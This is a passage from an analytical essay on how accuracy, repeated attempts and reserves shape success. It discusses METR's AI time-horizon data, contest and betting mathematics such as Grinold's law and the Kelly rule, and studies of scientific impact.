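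The Mythos figures are a weak test by themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were about 9 hours 40 minutes, Ord's ratio would fit exactly. The two horizons are also not independent, because METR reads both off a single curve with only two adjustable numbers. Doing better on very long tasks can therefore lower a system's 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

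Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *s* sets the overall scale and *k* sets the shape. When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had proposed. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI system, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. For Mythos, METR's two figures imply that *k* is about 0.7 or less. Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

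Ord may have conceded too much, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as he had pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose a system attempts 100 long tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. In each hour's worth of work, it fails 10 per cent of the remaining easy tasks and half of the remaining hard ones. It fails 30 of the 100 tasks in the first hour, 17 of the remaining 70 (24 per cent) in the second, and about 19 per cent of those left in the third. The overall failure rate falls because the hard tasks drop out faster, even though the rate for each task stays the same.

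There is good evidence that tasks of the same length do differ this much. When GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR aims for six runs of each task, and if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3 per cent of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that repeated runs of the same system on the same task all had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the 60 per cent or so expected if length alone set the chance of success. They also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. In that range, the time a task takes people is therefore a poor measure of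 how many steps it has, and going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Error repair could also make failures rarer as a task goes on, if a system comes to understand the task better and can fix what goes wrong. This is a common explanation for the human results. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. However, combining results from people of different abilities would have a similar effect, so the human results are not clear evidence of repair.

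Running AI systems repeatedly on the same tasks can help separate the two explanations. If a system fails at a constant rate, succeeding twice on a task is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. The task length at which two runs both succeed half the time should then be half of the 50% horizon, however much tasks differ in difficulty. If failures become rarer as a task goes on, it should be less than half. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, estimated this length from METR's data, and for the leading systems the typical result works out at about 70 per cent of the horizon. This does not support the idea that failures become rarer, and may mean that they become more common. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading systems in METR's newer data clearly departed from a constant rate, though three of the five in its older data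 still did. These findings are tentative because the paper is a preprint by a single author who relied heavily on AI tools, and its method assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

Differences in difficulty are thus the better-supported explanation for the gap between the two horizons, though the chain formula may still describe each individual task. Because of this gap, Mythos's 80% horizon would have to become about five times longer for it to complete 16-hour tasks four times out of five. The figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is open to dispute, because estimates of the 80% horizon depend on how one models the spread. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes rather than METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model, which treated tasks without measured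 human times separately, gave 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's.

### When rank decides the reward

A contest can turn a small difference in accuracy into a large difference in reward, even if nobody has to complete a long chain of steps. If the whole prize goes to the best entry, the runner-up gets nothing, however close the result.

Suppose two forecasting firms compete for a £1 million contract, which will go to the firm with the better average Brier score on a set of test questions. One firm is better by 0.02 per question on average, a gap worth only 1 per cent of the stake on each bet in the earlier model. On a single question, luck typically changes the difference between their scores by about 0.2. Over 25 questions, luck partly averages out, and its typical effect on the average difference falls to about 0.04. The better firm then wins about 69 per cent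 of the time, so its chance of the contract is worth £690,000 and its rival's £310,000. Over 400 questions, the effect of luck falls to only 0.01, and the better firm wins about 98 per cent of the time. A slightly more accurate firm can therefore expect most of the reward only if the contest is long enough, or precise enough, to show which firm is better.

In a large contest, a modest improvement can multiply a competitor's chance of winning and still leave it low. If 100 equally skilled people compete and their results follow a bell curve, each has a 1 per cent chance of coming first. Suppose one of them improves by half a standard deviation, enough to move an average result from the middle of the field to ahead of 69 per cent of it. Her chance of coming first more than triples, to about 3.2 per cent, so she will still lose about 97 times in 100.

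These gains depend on what the rivals do. If all 100 people improve by the same amount, each is back to a 1 per cent chance, so training that is well worth buying for one of them alone may gain the group nothing. The gains also depend on how close the contest is. The three wins a season that a baseball team could gain from better tactics might take it into the play-offs if it would otherwise just miss them, but not if it were twenty wins short.

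### When one error is fatal

When a chain breaks, the agent loses the task but can usually start another. A fatal error also prevents everything the agent would have done afterwards, so *n* in the formula has to include every fatal risk it will ever take. A forager who eats wild mushrooms 50 times a year for 20 years eats 1,000 such meals. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a deadly species for a safe one at each meal, she has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the 20 years. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10,000, her chance of surviving rises to 90 per cent, although the risk at each meal has fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

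Ordinary measures of accuracy barely reflect such differences. Suppose a particular basket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a deadly mushroom, and the forager is certain that it is safe. Her error adds only a millionth to her expected Brier score. But if she values her life as much as a million meals, then by eating from the basket she gains one meal and loses the equivalent of 1,000 on average. In the betting model, small errors rarely mattered because prices were spread evenly from 0 to 1. But the forager's choices all depend on whether a risk is above or below one in a million, so her accuracy matters most in a range where most forecasters would say "zero".

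Instead of becoming a better botanist, she could refuse every species that has a deadly lookalike. She would miss some good meals, but she would need much less skill than she would to tell the species apart. An investor who could be ruined by a run of losses has a similar choice between judging better and risking less.

For AI systems, the evidence is weakest for tasks that most need high reliability. According to METR's note, some tasks are worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot. But measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones. Without such data, the estimated horizon depends on which curve one chooses. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while Hamilton's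 curve, with *k* at 0.6, implies less than one minute.

### A test for a particular goal

Whether greater accuracy is worth the effort depends partly on whether errors can be repaired, whether rank decides the reward, and whether failure is final. These conditions depend on the situation as much as on the skill. A programmer who can fix the mistakes she finds in testing may gain little from making slightly fewer. In a competition with a single prize, the same improvement could decide whether she wins. In software for a spacecraft that can't be updated after launch, one remaining mistake may end the mission.

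If a person cannot repair her errors, she can estimate how many ruinous ones to expect by multiplying the number of steps by the chance of such an error at each step. Her chance of avoiding them all is roughly *e* raised to minus that number. If she expects one error, halving her error rate raises her chance of success from 37 to 61 per cent. If she expects only 0.01, she already succeeds 99 per cent of the time and has little to gain. If she expects ten, halving the rate still leaves her with less than a 1 per cent chance, and she would do better to shorten the task or find a way to catch mistakes. When failure is final, she should count the steps in all the tasks she expects to take on. When the reward depends on rank, she should compare her likely lead with how much luck affects the result. Extra accuracy helps most when the two are similar in size or the contest is nearly tied, and least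 when she is far ahead or hopelessly behind.

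## Repeated attempts and many opportunities

When a goal allows repeated attempts, each extra try is another chance to succeed, unlike an extra step in a chain, which is another chance to fail. A less able agent with many tries can therefore overtake a more able one with few, as Paul overtook Ruth. How many tries make up for a given lack of skill depends on whether the agent needs a single success, the best possible result, or a reliable profit across all the tries.

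### When one success is enough

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a chemist is looking for a compound that kills a particular mould, and each compound she tests has a 1 per cent chance of working. She needs about 229 tests for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. If better judgement about what to test raises the chance per compound to 2 per cent, she needs about 114. When successes are rare, doubling the chance that each test works helps about as much as doubling the number of tests, because the chance of finding at least one success depends almost entirely on the product of the two.

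Doubling skill has a bigger advantage over doubling the number of tries when successes are common. Two tries that each succeed with probability *p* will both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², or 1 − 2*p* + *p*², while one try at 2*p* fails with probability 1 − 2*p*. The difference, *p*², is 0.01 percentage points for the chemist and 9 percentage points for Ruth. Doubling the quality of her only pick would raise her chance to 60 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a second shop.

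Extra tries have diminishing returns. With a 1 per cent chance per compound, the chemist has a 50 per cent chance of success after 69 tests, 75 per cent after 138 and 99 per cent after 458. Since doubling her skill has the same effect as doubling her tests, the returns to skill diminish just as quickly. If she is going to run 458 tests anyway, better judgement can hardly improve her chance of success, but it would still save her time. Doubling her skill would cut the average number of tests she needs to find her first working compound from 100 to 50.

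### When only the best result counts

A photographer who will print one picture from a day's work cares only about the best one. Suppose her pictures score 50 on average, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. The table compares her with a more skilled photographer whose pictures average 60.

| Pictures taken | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Best score if the average is 50 | Best score if the average is 60 |
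|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1 | 85.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82.4 | 92.4 |

The more skilled photographer does about as well with 10 pictures as the other does with 100, so one standard deviation of skill is worth ten times as many tries. If she takes 100 pictures, the other needs about 2,600 to match her, or 26 times as many. Each extra point of skill adds a full point to the best picture, however many she takes, but each extra picture adds less than the one before. Going from 10 pictures to 100 adds almost 10 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 7.

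The photographer can also gain by taking more risks. If experimenting leaves her average at 50 but raises the standard deviation to 15, the best of her 100 pictures will score about 88, which beats the skilled photographer's 85. Her worst pictures will be much worse, but she can delete them.

### Many bets at once

An investor, by contrast, usually wants a total profit large enough that bad luck is unlikely to wipe it out. Suppose she bets £1 on whether each of many shares will beat the market, winning £1 when she is right and losing £1 when she is wrong. If she is right 52.5 per cent of the time, she makes an average of £0.05 per bet (£0.525 − £0.475). Luck typically moves the result of a single bet about £1 away from that average.

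Over *N* independent bets, her expected profit is £0.05 × *N*. Lucky wins and unlucky losses partly cancel out, so luck typically shifts her profit by only £1 × √*N*. Dividing the expected profit by this shift gives 0.05 × √*N*.

Investors know this relation as the *fundamental law of active management*, which Richard Grinold published in 1989. (Active management means trying to beat the market instead of tracking it.) The usual form is

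information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

The *information ratio* is the expected return above a benchmark, such as the market, divided by the typical variation in that excess return. The *information coefficient* measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 0.05 in the example.

With 400 bets, the investor can expect to make £20, and luck typically changes the result by £20, so her information ratio is 1. A second investor who is right 55 per cent of the time has a skill of 0.10 and needs only 100 bets to reach the same ratio. She can expect to make £10, and luck typically changes the result by £10. If she staked £2 on each bet, she would match the first investor's profit and risk. Doubling skill therefore raises the ratio as much as quadrupling breadth. Equal gains in skill add equal amounts to the ratio here, but the returns to breadth diminish.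 For the second investor, going from 100 to 200 bets raises the ratio from 1 to 1.41, and another 100 bets raise it only to 1.73.

In practice, investors have very little skill for breadth to multiply. Kahn (2018), in *The Future of Investment Management*, calls a correlation of 0.1 between forecasts and returns great. If returns follow a bell curve, an investor with that correlation correctly predicts whether a share will do better or worse than expected about 53 per cent of the time. Kahn puts the top tenth of fund managers at an information ratio of 1 or more before expenses. A manager with a ratio of exactly 1 would still fall behind her benchmark in about 16 per cent of years. The average manager has no skill by this measure, because one active investor's gain over the market is another's loss. Breadth can't help her, because she has no skill to multiply and every extra trade costs her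 money.

Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Equity Optimization Issues IV*, complained that investors used the formula to justify choosing from huge numbers of shares and changing their holdings often. They accepted the mathematics but said it ignores uncertainty about the forecasts and practical limits on investing. Skill and breadth are also hard to change separately. As *Quant 4.0* (2023) points out, an investor can find more bets by accepting weaker signals, but her forecasts then become less accurate on average. Suppose her best 100 bets have a skill of 0.10 and she adds 300 weaker ones with the same stake on each. The extra bets must have an average skill of at least 0.033, or her information ratio will fall.

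### Limits on acting on a forecast

Good judgement also earns less when an agent cannot fully act on it. In *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management* (2002), Clarke, de Silva and Thorley added a term for this to Grinold's formula:

information ratio = transfer coefficient × information coefficient × √breadth.

The *transfer coefficient* measures how closely an investor's actual holdings follow her forecasts. It is 1 if she can hold exactly the portfolio her forecasts imply, and lower if rules or costs prevent her.

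Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, worked through an example with an index of stocks from 21 countries, made-up forecasts and an assumed skill of 0.10. Without restrictions, the information ratio for a single month was 0.450. They then barred the fund from short selling (selling borrowed stocks to bet that their price will fall) and kept each country's share of the fund within 20 percentage points of its share of the index. The ratio fell to 0.302, which gives a transfer coefficient of 0.671.

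In France, for example, the unrestricted fund would have held 32.8 percentage points less than the index did. But the index held only 9.2 per cent there, so the restricted fund could only sell all its French shares, and most of that forecast went unused.

An investor would need about 49 per cent more skill or 2.2 times as many bets to make up for a transfer coefficient of 0.671. According to the 2002 paper, the coefficient ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 in practice. At 0.3, she would need eleven times as many bets. She would also find it hard to learn from her results, because only about 9 per cent of the variation in her performance would reflect how well her forecasts had done.

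Better forecasts still help a restricted investor because the transfer coefficient multiplies skill rather than capping it. Similarly, better decisions still help a person who acts on only half of them.

### Shared causes of failure

All three formulas assume that the tries are independent. Suppose that Paul's three shops all depend on one factory, which has an even chance of closing. If it closes, every shop fails; otherwise, each has an independent 30 per cent chance of lasting. Each shop still has a 15 per cent chance overall, but Paul's chance of getting at least one lasting shop falls from 39 to 33 per cent, and adding more shops could never raise it above 50 per cent.

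For bets, CFA Institute's *Technical Appendix to Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* gives a simple correction. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *ρ*, then *N* bets count as only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, which sounds harmless, 100 bets count as about 9. Even a thousand count as fewer than 10, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Independent luck cancels out over many bets, but luck that affects all of them stays. Kahn gives an example with 20 shares whose prices each vary by 35 per cent a year. If they are unrelated, a fund that holds them equally varies by only about 8 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 between shares, a fund with a large number of them still varies by about 25 per cent.

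This loss of breadth matters when all the bets would gain from the same event. An investor who expects one oil company to do better than another can buy shares in the first and short-sell the second, so that a change in the oil price mostly cancels out. In the CFA Institute's model, the measure of skill rises to reflect this, which for such bets more than makes up for the lower breadth. Paul can't do this because he can't profit from a shop that fails.

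An agent's own method can be a shared cause too. If an investor's way of picking shares stops working for a year, it fails on all her bets at once. Qian and Hua allowed for this in *Active Risk and Information Ratio* by treating skill as varying from one period to the next. *The generalized fundamental law of active management* gives a formula that combines this variation with breadth. Suppose an investor's skill averages 0.05 and typically varies by 0.05 between periods. Her information ratio is 0.45 with 100 bets in each period, 0.71 with 400 and 0.98 with 10,000. Grinold's original formula would give 0.5, 1 and 5. Her ratio cannot exceed 1, which is her average skill divided by its variation, however many bets she adds. To exceed that limit, she would need a better method, or a second one that fails at different times.

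### Recognising a success, and surviving failures

A chemist with 229 compounds, at least one of which probably works, has gained little if she cannot tell which. If she picks one at random, her chance of success is 1 per cent. Suppose she has a quick test that passes every working compound but also 5 per cent of the useless ones. Only about 17 per cent of the compounds that pass will work, and making more compounds does not change that proportion. Improving the test so that it passes only 1 per cent of the useless ones raises the proportion to about half. The same problem arises when people draw many answers from an AI model and keep only one.

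Poor judgement also wastes tries when only the best result counts, because someone still has to pick it out. If the photographer's opinion of her pictures has a correlation of 0.5 with their real quality, the one she picks from 100 will on average be only half as far above her typical picture as the best of them is. She would do about as well choosing from six pictures with perfect judgement.

Attempts can also be expensive. If each of the chemist's tests costs £1,000, finding a working compound will cost her £100,000 on average with a 1 per cent chance of success per test, and £50,000 with a 2 per cent chance. The better judgement is therefore worth up to £50,000 to her, but only up to £50 if each test costs £1. She can make up for weaker judgement by running more tests only if she has the money for them.

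Some failures also rule out further attempts. Suppose each time a prisoner tries to escape, he has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of being moved to a cell from which nobody escapes. If neither happens, he can try again. Even with unlimited attempts, his chance of ever escaping is only 10 / (10 + 10), or 50 per cent, because each attempt carries the same risk of being moved. If he doubles his chance of success on each attempt, or halves his chance of being moved, his overall chance of escaping rises to 67 per cent.

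More attempts don't help when *p* is zero. Raising the chance of success from zero to even one in a thousand makes success possible, which no number of attempts can do. An agent often doesn't know whether success is possible. Suppose the chemist thinks there is an even chance that her whole family of compounds is useless, and that otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance of working. Her first test then has a 1 per cent chance of success, as before, but her chance of having succeeded after 229 tests is just under 50 per cent instead of 90 per cent. If the first 114 tests all fail, she should think there is only about a 9 per cent chance that the family can work. A chemist who reasons well will by then be looking for another family, while one who relies on persistence may go on testing this one for years.

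### Learning from mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the chemist learns nothing from failed tests. If her chance of success started at 1 per cent and rose by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, she would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success after about 59 tests instead of 229. She might then do better to start testing at once than to spend months deciding where to begin.

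The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a general argument of this kind in *When is rationality useful?*. He divided success into doing useful things and avoiding mistakes, and thought that rationality techniques help mainly with avoiding mistakes. They therefore matter least where people learn more from making mistakes than from reasoning in advance. This can be because mistakes do little harm, as when someone is learning chess, or because the world is too complicated to predict, as when someone starts a company. The techniques also matter less in fields such as music, where success takes years of motivated work. They matter most where one mistake can do great harm, or where people get little feedback and can find their errors only by examining their own ideas, as in philosophy. Ngo blamed a few bad philosophical assumptions for holding astronomy back for millennia.

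Ngo called his model "very leaky" and offered no data. Its claim about feedback fits the cases already described better than its claim about low-stakes mistakes. Each unwise bunt did a baseball team little harm, yet managers did not learn from them because luck hid the harm. Many low-stakes attempts teach an agent only if she can tell which went wrong and why. His example of the entrepreneur is also doubtful, since a failed shop can cost its owner her savings, and she may be unable to open another even if she learned a great deal.

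He also argued that in almost all research the quality of a person's few best ideas is what matters, however many mistakes she makes. As with the photographer, somebody has to pick out the good ones. Ngo described how a community can do much of this filtering without much individual rationality, because people criticise other people's ideas more harshly than their own. On this view, careful reasoning is partly a substitute for colleagues, so a researcher who works alone needs more of it.

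### Scientific and creative careers

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has long argued that creative success depends heavily on how many works a person produces. According to his *equal-odds rule*, each of a person's works has on average the same chance of becoming a hit, so the number of hits is proportional to the number of works. At a hit rate of 2 per cent, a composer with 400 pieces can expect eight hits, and one with 100 pieces can expect two. The rule also applies within a career. The most productive years tend to have the most hits, and the proportion of hits shows no steady trend with age. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* lists extraordinary productivity and working on many different ideas and projects at once as the two main factors that Simonton found in studying geniuses.

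The equal-odds rule predicts that a scientist's hit rate is unrelated to how much she publishes, as *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* explains. Hit rates can still differ from one scientist to another, and in *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues devised a test for such differences. The link between quantity and quality may also vary between people. *Not Quite Equal Odds* reports that, for ideas, it depends on openness to experience, a personality trait.

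The rule also doesn't show what would happen if a particular person doubled her output. She might do it by finishing projects she would otherwise have dropped, much as an investor can make more bets by accepting weaker signals. Early successes may also bring money and assistants that make later work possible, in which case quality partly causes quantity.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate the effects of the number of papers, luck and individual differences. Their main results come from 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no long gaps. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after it appeared. Only 5 per cent of the physicists had written a paper that received 200 or more citations in that time.

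A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work in chemistry after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they wrote at each stage fully explained this. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the timing of the most cited paper looked the same as in the real careers.

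One would expect this pattern if each paper were an independent draw from the same distribution. It also suggests that practice did not noticeably improve these physicists' papers after they began publishing, at least as measured by citations. In this respect, their papers differ from the tests of a chemist who learns from every failure. However, the sample leaves out people who gave up early, some of whom may have left because their first papers did badly.

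Number and luck alone did not explain the differences between physicists. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper by every physicist drew its citations from one common distribution, so that people differed only in how many papers they wrote. It failed to reproduce how the citations of the best paper rise with output, or how they relate to the citations of the same person's other papers. They then gave each physicist a constant factor, *Q*:

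citations of a paper = *Q* × *p*.

Here *p* is a multiplier (not a probability) that represents the luck of the project, and it follows the same distribution for everybody. The new model fitted the data closely. *Q* also changed little over a career. For 95 per cent of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in *Q* between the first and second halves of their careers was within the range of chance.

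On a logarithmic scale, luck has an estimated variance of 0.93 and *Q* 0.21, so luck accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in the citations of a single paper. But over 30 papers luck mostly averages out, and *Q* then accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the variation in physicists' averages. People with a high *Q* also tend to publish somewhat more papers, with a correlation of about 0.34.

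According to the model, a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations. With a *Q* of 10, the best would get about 250. Doubling the number of papers adds only 7 citations in the first case and more than 50 in the second. Sinatra and colleagues concluded that someone with a low *Q* cannot gain much by writing more, although both physicists gain about the same proportion, a fifth to a quarter. Doubling *Q* doubles the citations of the best paper. A physicist whose *Q* stayed the same would have to write roughly 950 papers instead of 100 to get that increase, based on the model's estimate of luck.

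Sinatra and colleagues calculated *Q* from citations, so it includes anything that consistently raises a person's citations and is not a measure of reasoning quality. They could not say how far it depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether *Q* reflects ability at all. In its model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy other references from those papers, so papers that already have citations attract more. An updated version of this model could explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers, even if all scientists are equally talented.

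*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the *Q* model to creative careers and got results consistent with those for science. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) examined how impact changes within a career, which a constant *Q* cannot capture, and proposed that people have periods when their work does better than usual. If so, extra attempts during a good period are worth more than the same number at another time.

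## What resources add, and how they limit the use of good reasoning

Trying uses up resources, so an agent that runs out of money can make no more attempts, however good its judgement. Its reserves therefore determine how long its judgement has to produce results. Resources also determine how much of that judgement the agent can use, since even an excellent plan needs materials, workers and permission to have any effect.

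### Surviving a run of bad luck

Suppose a gambler starts with *k* units of money and bets one unit at a time at even money, against a bank that never runs out. She wins each bet with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and she stops only if she loses everything. The odds favour her, but an early losing streak may finish her before they can tell. Her chance of never going broke is

1 − ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ.

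Lancaster University's *Repeated trials and simple random walks* gives a simple argument for the exponent. The gambler takes one pound out of her pocket and plays until she has lost it, then takes out the next. She goes broke only if she loses all *k* of these games, which are independent. So if *R* is the chance of going broke when starting with one pound, the chance when starting with *k* pounds is *R*ᵏ.

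Someone with one unit loses her first bet with probability 1 − *p* and is broke. If she wins, she has two units, and her chance of going broke is then *R*². So *R* = (1 − *p*) + *pR*², which has two solutions, 1 and (1 − *p*)/*p*. Columbia University's *Gambler’s Ruin Problem* shows which one applies by working out the chance of reaching a target fortune before going broke, then letting the target grow without limit. If *p* is above one half, *R* is (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is one half or less, *R* is 1, and she will eventually go broke however much she starts with.

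| Starting units | Survives if she wins 51% of bets | 52% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 33.0% | 55.1% | 86.6% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

A gambler who wins 51 per cent of her bets and starts with 50 units survives about as often as one who wins 55 per cent and starts with ten. The *edge* is the average profit per unit staked, which at even money is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. It is 0.02 for the first gambler and 0.10 for the second. When the edge is small, the chance of going broke is close to *e* raised to the power −2 × edge × reserves, where reserves are the number of units she starts with. Edge times reserves is 1 for both gamblers. Doubling the edge therefore helps survival as much as doubling the reserves, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

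Even the 55 per cent gambler goes broke 82 per cent of the time if she starts with a single unit. More than half of these failures happen on the first bet, which leaves her with the same record as an unskilled gambler who loses the first bet.

The same sums apply to a business. Suppose Ruth's shop makes or loses £1,000 each month, and 55 per cent of months are good. With £1,000 in savings she has an 18 per cent chance of never running out of money, and with £10,000 she has about an 87 per cent chance. A rival whose months are good only 51 per cent of the time would need £50,000 for the same 87 per cent chance. But Ruth's profit averages only £100 a month. If she takes that much to live on, her average gain falls to zero, and larger savings can only delay the point at which she runs out of money.

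The protection that reserves give depends on how many bets they cover, so an agent can also make itself safer by betting less. A gambler with £100 can cover ten bets of £10 or 50 bets of £2. But smaller bets also earn less. A gambler with a 55 per cent chance of winning makes an average of £1 on each £10 bet, while one with a 51 per cent chance makes 4p on each £2 bet. If both start with £100, they are equally likely to avoid going broke, but the first makes money 25 times as fast.

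### How much to stake

How much to risk depends on what the gambler wants. Staking everything on every bet gives the largest possible average fortune, but it usually ends in losing everything. After ten such bets, a gambler who wins 55 per cent of the time has on average 2.6 times her starting money, but she has a 99.75 per cent chance of having nothing and a 0.25 per cent chance of having 1,024 times what she started with.

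Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked instead for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If a gambler stakes a fixed fraction *f* of what she has, a win multiplies her money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The growth rate per bet is the average of the logarithms:

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

At even money this is highest when *f* equals the edge. If a winning bet pays *b* times the stake, the best fraction is the edge divided by *b*, which is known as the *Kelly rule*. Kelly showed that a gambler who follows it will eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

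A gambler who wins 55 per cent of the time should therefore stake 10 per cent of her money on each bet. Her money then grows by about 0.5 per cent per bet and typically doubles in 138 bets. One who wins 51 per cent of the time should stake 2 per cent, and doubling her money takes almost 3,500 bets. The first gambler's edge is five times as large, but her money grows about 25 times as fast, because she earns more on each pound staked and can safely stake a larger share of her money. Better judgement has increasing returns here, while doubling the starting money only doubles the final amount.

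This growth lasts only while the gambler can keep finding bets at the same odds. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races, had to allow for the effect of his own bets on the odds.

### Overestimating an edge

The Kelly rule uses the true probability, which a real gambler has to estimate. The table shows what typically happens to £100 after 200 even-money bets if the true chance of winning is 55 per cent but the gambler sizes the bets using a different estimate.

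| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical result after 200 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 0 | £100 |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.38% | £212 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.50% | £272 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | £97 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | £4 |

The gambler who believes her chance of winning is 60 per cent is right to bet and has picked the right side, but her money does not grow because she stakes twice the Kelly amount. Ziemba and MacLean point out in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that this stake reduces growth to zero. If she stakes more than that, she can expect to lose nearly everything, even with a real advantage.

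The loss of growth is roughly proportional to the square of the error, as in the betting model with evenly spread prices. But here an error of only 5 percentage points removes all the growth, because the price is only 5 points from the truth. Grady and colleagues give the general relation for a gambler who bets in proportion to her beliefs. Her growth rate equals the market's error minus her own, with both errors measured by how far the stated probabilities diverge from the true ones. She therefore makes money only if her beliefs are more accurate than the price.

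Underestimating an edge is safer than overestimating it. A gambler who sees no edge doesn't bet, and one who stakes half the Kelly amount still gets about three-quarters of the growth she would get from staking all of it. When edges are small, someone who stakes the full amount has about a 50 per cent chance of losing half her starting money at some point, compared with about 12.5 per cent for someone who stakes half of it. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment that the investor Mohnish Pabrai gave an 80 per cent chance of at least doubling, a 19 per cent chance of breaking even and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Under the Kelly rule he would have put in 97.5 per cent of his wealth, but he put in 10 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of total loss is hard to estimate, and he had other uses for the money.

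Knowing that the odds are in their favour does little for people who bet the wrong amounts. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were finance and economics students or young finance professionals. They knew that the coin had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and that they could keep their winnings, up to a limit that turned out to be $250. In the researchers' simulations, betting a constant 10 to 20 per cent of the current balance on heads reached the limit about 95 per cent of the time. Only 21 per cent of the players reached it, and 28 per cent went bust.

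Eighteen players bet all their money on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. The average stake was a sensible 15 per cent of the player's money, but players swung between very small bets and very large ones. They had accurate information and enough money to use it, so their problem was poor reasoning. The skill may not be hard to teach. After talking to the players, Haghani and Dewey thought the players would do better a second time, but nobody tested this. A player who always bet $1 on heads would have had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of ever going broke, but would have won just $60 on average in 300 flips.

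Grady and colleagues set AI systems a harder version of the problem, in which they had to find an edge as well as decide how much to stake. Each system went through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time, with years of past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds, and could write and test its own prediction programs. Every system lost money on average over its five runs, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit, and several systems went broke in some runs. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers on sports prediction and betting did not help.

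The test was hard to win because the bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3 per cent, so a system could match the bookmakers' accuracy exactly and still lose about 5 per cent of everything it staked. But it needed to place only one bet on each day of matches, and that bet could be a penny. A system that recognised it had no edge could have finished the season with nearly all its money. The heavy losses suggest that these systems, from early 2026, were poor at judging how good their own forecasts were, or at acting on that judgement.

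### When one input holds back another

An agent with ample reserves may still be unable to use better reasoning. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* observes that a baseball batter with a perfect brain would still miss balls that are out of reach or too fast. The brain and the body are *complements*, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. In the extreme case, one of them is the limiting factor, but most complements are less rigid.

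Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily a firm can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which a firm minimising its costs will increase its use of one input relative to another when the first becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the second. If the elasticity is zero, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions.

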